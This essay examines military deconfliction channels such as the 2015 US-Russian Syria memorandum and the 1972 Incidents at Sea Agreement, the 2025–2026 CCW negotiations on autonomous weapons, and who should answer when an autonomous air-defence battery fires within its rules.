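The US and Russian defence ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety over Syria on 20 October 2015, three weeks after Russia began bombing there. They kept the text secret at Russia's request. The Pentagon said the memorandum required aircrews to fly professionally and use agreed radio frequencies, and set up a telephone line between the two forces. It did not provide for sharing intelligence or targets.

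Five weeks later Turkey, a member of the American-led coalition, shot down the Su-24. The memorandum was meant to keep aircraft apart over Syria and did not change Turkey's rule for its own border. An agreed frequency between Russian crews and Turkish controllers could have settled whether the bomber's crew heard the warnings. Putin complained that Russia had told the Americans where and when its aircraft would fly. It is unclear what the Americans knew, or whether they could have told Turkey in time.

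After the shootdown, Russia cut its military contacts with Turkey just when the two air forces needed them most. The two countries signed their own flight safety memorandum for Syria in January 2017. Russia also announced that it was suspending its flight safety arrangement with the United States after American forces struck a Syrian air base that April, and again after they shot down a Syrian jet in June. The two militaries kept talking both times, but governments are evidently tempted to close such channels in protest.

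A telephone line also depends on honest answers. In February 2018, American officers used the Syrian line to ask about a force advancing on their position in eastern Syria. Russian officers said it was not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then attacked it, killing Russian mercenaries. The denial did not prevent the deaths, though it may have made it easier for Moscow to play them down.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, serves national leaders. It is too slow to stop a shot, but it can help them find out afterwards whether the other side meant to fire. In 2019 the United States and Iran had no comparable line and often passed messages through Switzerland.

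The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union regulates behaviour before anyone fires. It requires ships to follow the international rules against collisions and forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's passing ships. It also requires advance notice of dangerous exercises and regular meetings where the two navies review complaints. It does not limit how many ships either side may have or where they may go on the high seas, which probably made it easier to sign.

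Naval officers often credit the agreement with making encounters safer, but the two fleets still threatened each other during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Such an agreement can discourage captains from deliberately intimidating each other, but it can't prevent misunderstandings. Britain signed a similar one with the Soviet Union in 1986, and a Russian pilot still fired at a British Rivet Joint in 2022 after misunderstanding his orders.

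Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre proposed a version for machines in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Governments would agree on how their autonomous ships, aircraft and other systems should behave when they meet those of another state, so that each side could better predict what the other's machines would do. Such an agreement could address dangers like the two automatic batteries that keep firing back at each other, for example by requiring a system to stop firing once the immediate attack on it has ended.

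The 1972 text requires aircraft commanders to use the "greatest caution and prudence" when they approach the other side. An experienced pilot understands that phrase, but a programmer adapting it for autonomous weapons would have to turn it into metres and seconds. Once both governments had agreed on the figures, their machines might follow them more consistently than crews do. However, neither government could easily inspect the other's software, and each would worry that publishing its distances would show an opponent how close it could safely come. Incidents would provide some evidence of cheating, although a government could always blame a fault.

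### The talks in Geneva

The broadest negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or needlessly cruel. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 an expert group adopted a non-binding set of elements for a future instrument. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this "a monumental result" after three years and 30 days of formal meetings, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week.

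Human Rights Watch was less pleased with the final text. Its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that Russia and the United States insisted on weakening it. The text lost its references to predictability, reliability and ethical considerations. The chair had already dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful systems. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that some delegations thought the word "shall" sounded too much like a treaty.

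At the convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November, members agreed that experts should develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states at the UN General Assembly in October had called for negotiations. Because any party can block a decision, some observers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention.

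These texts are mainly about protecting people from unlawful attacks in war. The most detailed draft that bears on a border shootdown is the *Rolling text* (2025), which the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) was using in December 2025. It covers systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, even if a person set the target's parameters, so a battery running Turkey's rule would probably be covered. It has no provision on escalation between states, and the chair did not mention the subject when he summarised the adopted report in September. However, Austria told the same meeting that autonomous weapons have a "fundamental impact on peace and security".

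Some of the draft's measures would limit escalation anyway. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements a system can carry out by itself, and ensure that people can deactivate it in time. A cap of one engagement would stop a faulty battery from firing all its missiles, but it would not have prevented the Su-24 shootdown, which took only one.

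The tougher rules that the ICRC wants would not keep the political decision with political leaders either. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. This makes sense for protecting civilians, since a bus is unlikely to be mistaken for a tank. But the rules would still let the battery fire on a Russian bomber, because the bomber is military by nature and the battery would be targeting the aircraft, even with two men inside it.

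The September report widened the gap. Human Rights Watch says the changes narrowed the text's scope from all international law to humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Whether a state at peace may shoot down an intruder depends first on the law of airspace and the rules on when states may use force. A battery could therefore comply with every restriction in the text and still start a crisis. Negotiators could close part of the gap with a paragraph requiring political approval before a state deploys such systems on a peaceful border. Russia would probably object because it told the September meeting that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

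### Who answers for a shot within the rules

Suppose a Turkish battery shoots down a Russian bomber exactly as its rule requires, and Russia breaks off relations. Turkey is legally responsible as a state, but that does not settle which of its officials should answer for the crisis. The expert group's draft does not settle this either, beyond stating that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

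The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it might be unfair to blame anyone for the actions of a truly autonomous weapon, because neither the programmer nor the commander could predict or control them. His worry is weaker here because the battery did what its rule required, and people had chosen that rule.

The person who wrote the rule made choices that nobody else may have noticed. After a minister approves a sentence about aircraft that violate the border, someone has to decide how the software should treat an aircraft of unknown nationality and what it should do if headquarters does not reply. The writer had months to think about these choices, without the pressure of an incoming missile, but did not choose the policy and could not know what relations with Moscow would be like on the day the rule was applied.

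The officer who switched the battery on knew that morning's news, or could have found it out, and he was the last person able to compare it with the rule. He could have asked for new instructions or left the system in a mode that needed approval for each shot. If he knew that Russian bombers were nearby and said nothing, it is hard to excuse him because the machine worked properly. But he may have had orders to activate it and no authority to change its settings. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, calls the position of a person who takes the blame for a system he barely controls a "moral crumple zone". Turkey's pilots were in something like that position in 2016, when officials blamed them for a shot that the government had first defended as following its own rules.

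The case for holding the minister responsible is that only he had the authority to risk the country's relations with Russia for the sake of its border, and parliament and the voters can remove him if they think he was wrong. If he could escape blame because a machine fired, he would have an incentive to delegate more. Davutoğlu accepted this kind of responsibility for the shootdown of the Su-24. A minister might object that he could not fully understand the technical document he approved, but that is a poor excuse if he never asked how the system would behave. He might also object that he inherited the document from a predecessor, but that excuse gets weaker every month he leaves the rule in force.

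The minister seems to bear the largest share of the blame, provided he knew what he was approving. Officials could make sure he did by showing him specific cases before he signs the rules. One case might read, "A silent military aircraft, probably Russian, crosses for 17 seconds. The battery fires." If he approves that case, he is responsible for it. If the case was left out, much of the blame moves to whoever drafted the rules. An officer who learned something important on the day and kept it to himself also deserves a good part of the blame.

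A stricter view is that governments should never delegate certain decisions to fire, whether to a machine or a pilot. The strongest candidates are decisions to shoot at a nuclear power's crewed aircraft when it is not attacking, and to strike the site a shot came from. Whether either is wise depends on how the other government will react that day, which nobody writing a rule in advance can know. Waiting also tends to be less dangerous in these cases. An intruder that is not attacking will often leave by itself, and Kennedy could put off his strike on the Cuban missile site overnight.

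Opponents can reply that Russia would soon learn to cross the border when the minister was unavailable. Crews would also still have to judge whether an aircraft was attacking, so an anxious crew could treat almost any intruder as an attacker and fire in self-defence. The stricter view therefore requires a narrow definition of an attack and a minister, or a deputy with the same authority, who can be reached at any hour. On 24 November 2015 the minister would have had five minutes to respond, and if nobody had reached him, the bomber would have flown back to its base.
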